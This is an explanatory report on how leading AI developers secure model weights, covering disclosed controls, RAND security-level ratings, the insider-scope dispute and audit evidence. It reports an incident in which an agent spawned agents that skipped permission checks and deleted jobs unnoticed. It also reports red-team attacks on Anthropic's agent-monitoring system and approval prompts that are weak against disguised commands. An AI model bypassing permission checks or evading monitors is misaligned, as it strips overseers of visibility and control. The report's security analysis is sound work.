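In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Most recently, Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard. How much the audits help protect weights will depend on whether the standards cover who can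 read them.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic lists ten controls for weights in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. They include two-party approval, hardware keys, approved devices, hourly sign-ins, approved network locations and caps on outgoing data. Employees' devices also run only pre-approved programs, and cloud policies block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. Anthropic separates networks by sensitivity and collects security logs in one place.

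Attested key release isn't among the ten controls, although Anthropic helped write the 2025 design for it. The company calls the ten its "notable" controls, so it may have others.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, but redacted the caveats and did not identify the six, so readers can't tell whether these are minor exceptions or large gaps. In February, the list had one visible redaction, in a footnote on two-party approval.

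Anthropic said in August that protecting weights is getting harder because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies and because models are improving faster than defenses. It also expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it closes other routes to an unrestricted model, for example by verifying customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

Dario Amodei announced further measures in a November 2026 essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software components with its own. These measures go beyond the isolated inference that Anthropic was planning in October. But "isolated" can mean anything from a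 separate network segment to an air gap, and how much a thief with a stolen account could do would depend on which it is.

OpenAI described its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a post from June 2024. Access to storage that holds sensitive weights needs approval from more than one party and expires after a set time. Its access service uses a language model to suggest the narrowest role that fits a request. The research network can send data only to approved destinations. In another post that year, OpenAI called for AI chips that could prove their identity before receiving the key to encrypted weights, but presented this as a goal for the industry.

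The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could significantly help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company argues that strong security at one developer does much less good if others don't match it. This is true of the risk that someone obtains a comparable model, but other developers' weak security doesn't make Google's own weights less worth protecting.

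xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in its 2025 risk framework that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

In the table, "not disclosed" means only that the named document doesn't report the control:

| Developer and document | Attackers it aims to withstand | Second approver for weights | Access expires | Attested key release |
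|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Risk Reports* of 2026 | Most non-state attackers, and insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, infrastructure post of 2024 | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, framework of 2025 | Depends on the model's abilities, from SL2 to SL4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI, framework of 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

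The table probably understates what some companies do. For example, Google describes its reviewed code and short-lived tickets in its general security documents but not in its AI framework. OpenAI's post is more than two years old, and the company's controls have presumably changed since then.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Free Press Journal quotes Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

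Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models required cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

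A rating of SL3 or just below roughly matches Anthropic's own documents, in which the company says that it isn't protected against sophisticated insiders or advanced state attackers and that no other frontier developer is either. Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a separate set of protections from RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes those who can get access to the systems that process weights, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still miss SL3.

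### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 included "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, but a footnote limited the promise of robust controls to "basic" insiders, who have no access to "systems that process model weights". The promise did not extend to "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access or can request it temporarily. Anthropic reproduces the wording in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*.

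"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access rather than their skill, so a new researcher who is allowed to request the weights is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the finance department is a basic one.

The new wording took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, the standard also no longer promised protection against a large group of ordinary employees.

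Critics then asked whether the footnote also covered people outside Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the machines that run Claude. Their technicians and some of their executives can reach those machines, and some may be able to log in to them. On the broad reading, these people have access to systems that process weights, so they would be sophisticated insiders. Anthropic would then not have promised to stop them, even though some work for its competitors.

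On the narrow reading, a sophisticated insider is someone with authorized access to the weights themselves. Most of these people work at Anthropic. A partner's technician who has physical access to the server but no permission to read the weights is not a sophisticated insider, and so stays in scope. An Anthropic employee who took part in the debate understood the policy this way, although he couldn't explain why the company had written "systems".

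Under the broad reading, the standard is much weaker than it appears, but Anthropic can meet it more easily. Under the narrow reading, Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against its partners' staff. One critic argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise, because a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights. The employee's impression was that the company did meet the standard, but he said he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

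Other participants replied that a well-built cloud gives its staff no technical means of reading customers' data. Their example was Amazon's Nitro System, which the security firm NCC Group has reviewed and which has no administrator account that can bypass its protection. This is a good answer to the worry that someone could log in to the server, but a weaker one to the worry that someone could physically open it. Since then, researchers have broken the protected memory of Intel and AMD servers with devices costing less than $200, which supports the critic's general point. But they didn't attack Amazon's design or try to get their equipment past the guards at a real data center.

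The footnote's wording partly supports both readings. "Systems that process model weights" plainly covers more than the weights, which favors the broad reading. But Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and a technician at Amazon isn't one. Requesting temporary access also sounds like something Anthropic's own staff do through its approval system. The standard deals separately with outside partners, which must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. On balance, the text seems to leave partners' staff in scope, though not explicitly.

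Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* words the exclusion in two ways, which leaves unclear whom it means. One version covers "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", as if these were separate groups. The other defines sophisticated insiders by their access, as before. The August report again leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope.

Anthropic recommends stricter security for the whole industry than it commits to on its own. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says all developers should have to protect against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and it cites RAND's SL4.

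### Evidence open to outsiders

Certificates are the easiest evidence to obtain. In 2025, Anthropic held four, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company manages information security systematically. These certificates help customers worried about their data, but the auditors don't test whether a team of professional thieves could steal the model. The company also has a large say in which systems the audit covers.

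Audits of particular controls are more relevant. Before Anthropic activated ASL-3, outside auditors examined the design and made what the company called important suggestions for improving it, which it didn't describe. Anthropic also hires experts to attack its systems, but the 2025 report only mentions these tests and gives no details, such as how far the attackers got.

Outsiders learn much more from a test with a published result, even when the result is bad. In February and March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The monitoring is one way Anthropic would notice an agent trying to reach the weights, though the test didn't directly concern weight access.

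Anthropic's February report contains evidence that people stop reading routine approval requests. Anthropic examined the prompts that ask employees to approve commands written by its coding agent. It judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost no request turns out to be malicious. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. These prompts are separate from two-party control of weights, and an approver probably takes a request for weights more seriously.

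An accident described in the August report is more worrying. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An agent that had copied a weight file instead might have gone unnoticed, because copying deletes nothing. The company says it has since added controls that would very likely block the same route, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

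Outside reviewers can see more than the public. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR all of the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received private material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in 2026, and concluded that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. This is good evidence that reviewers who depend on a company for access can still publicly disagree with it. However, the review covered the risks of automated R&D, so it gives no assurance about the security of model weights.

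Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has rules on how the company chooses outside reviewers, what they may see and what their reviews must cover. But it no longer lists the controls that each safety level requires, because Anthropic found the lists "overly rigid", as it explained in February. A broad goal lets the company replace a poor control with a better one. It also gives outsiders less to check, because deciding whether Anthropic is "highly protected" takes judgment, unlike confirming a fact such as whether it has two-party control.

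Companies have a fair reason for redacting. A description of which control has an exception, and for whom, would be a great help to a thief. SB 53 allows redactions for security but requires the developer to describe their nature and justify them. Numbers are less dangerous to publish than descriptions, and an auditor could confirm several that would reveal a good deal about access to weights:

- how many people could request the weights and get them within a day;
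- how many exceptions let one person reach readable weights alone;
- what share of fake requests the approvers refuse;
- how many key releases have no matching record of a machine starting;
- how many old software versions can still receive the key.

A company that reported 12 exceptions one year and three the next would reveal almost nothing useful to a thief, but a customer or regulator could see whether matters were improving. An auditor would need to check the numbers, since a developer could otherwise choose a flattering definition of "exception".

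Amodei has proposed a more thorough check, with independent assessors working inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, to see whether the companies follow their security rules. An assessor who could watch a week of approvals would learn things that an annual audit cannot show. But giving assessors the same access as employees also gives thieves more accounts to steal and more people to bribe. To check compliance, assessors need the access policies, the logs, the code and the right to question staff, but not permission to read the weights.
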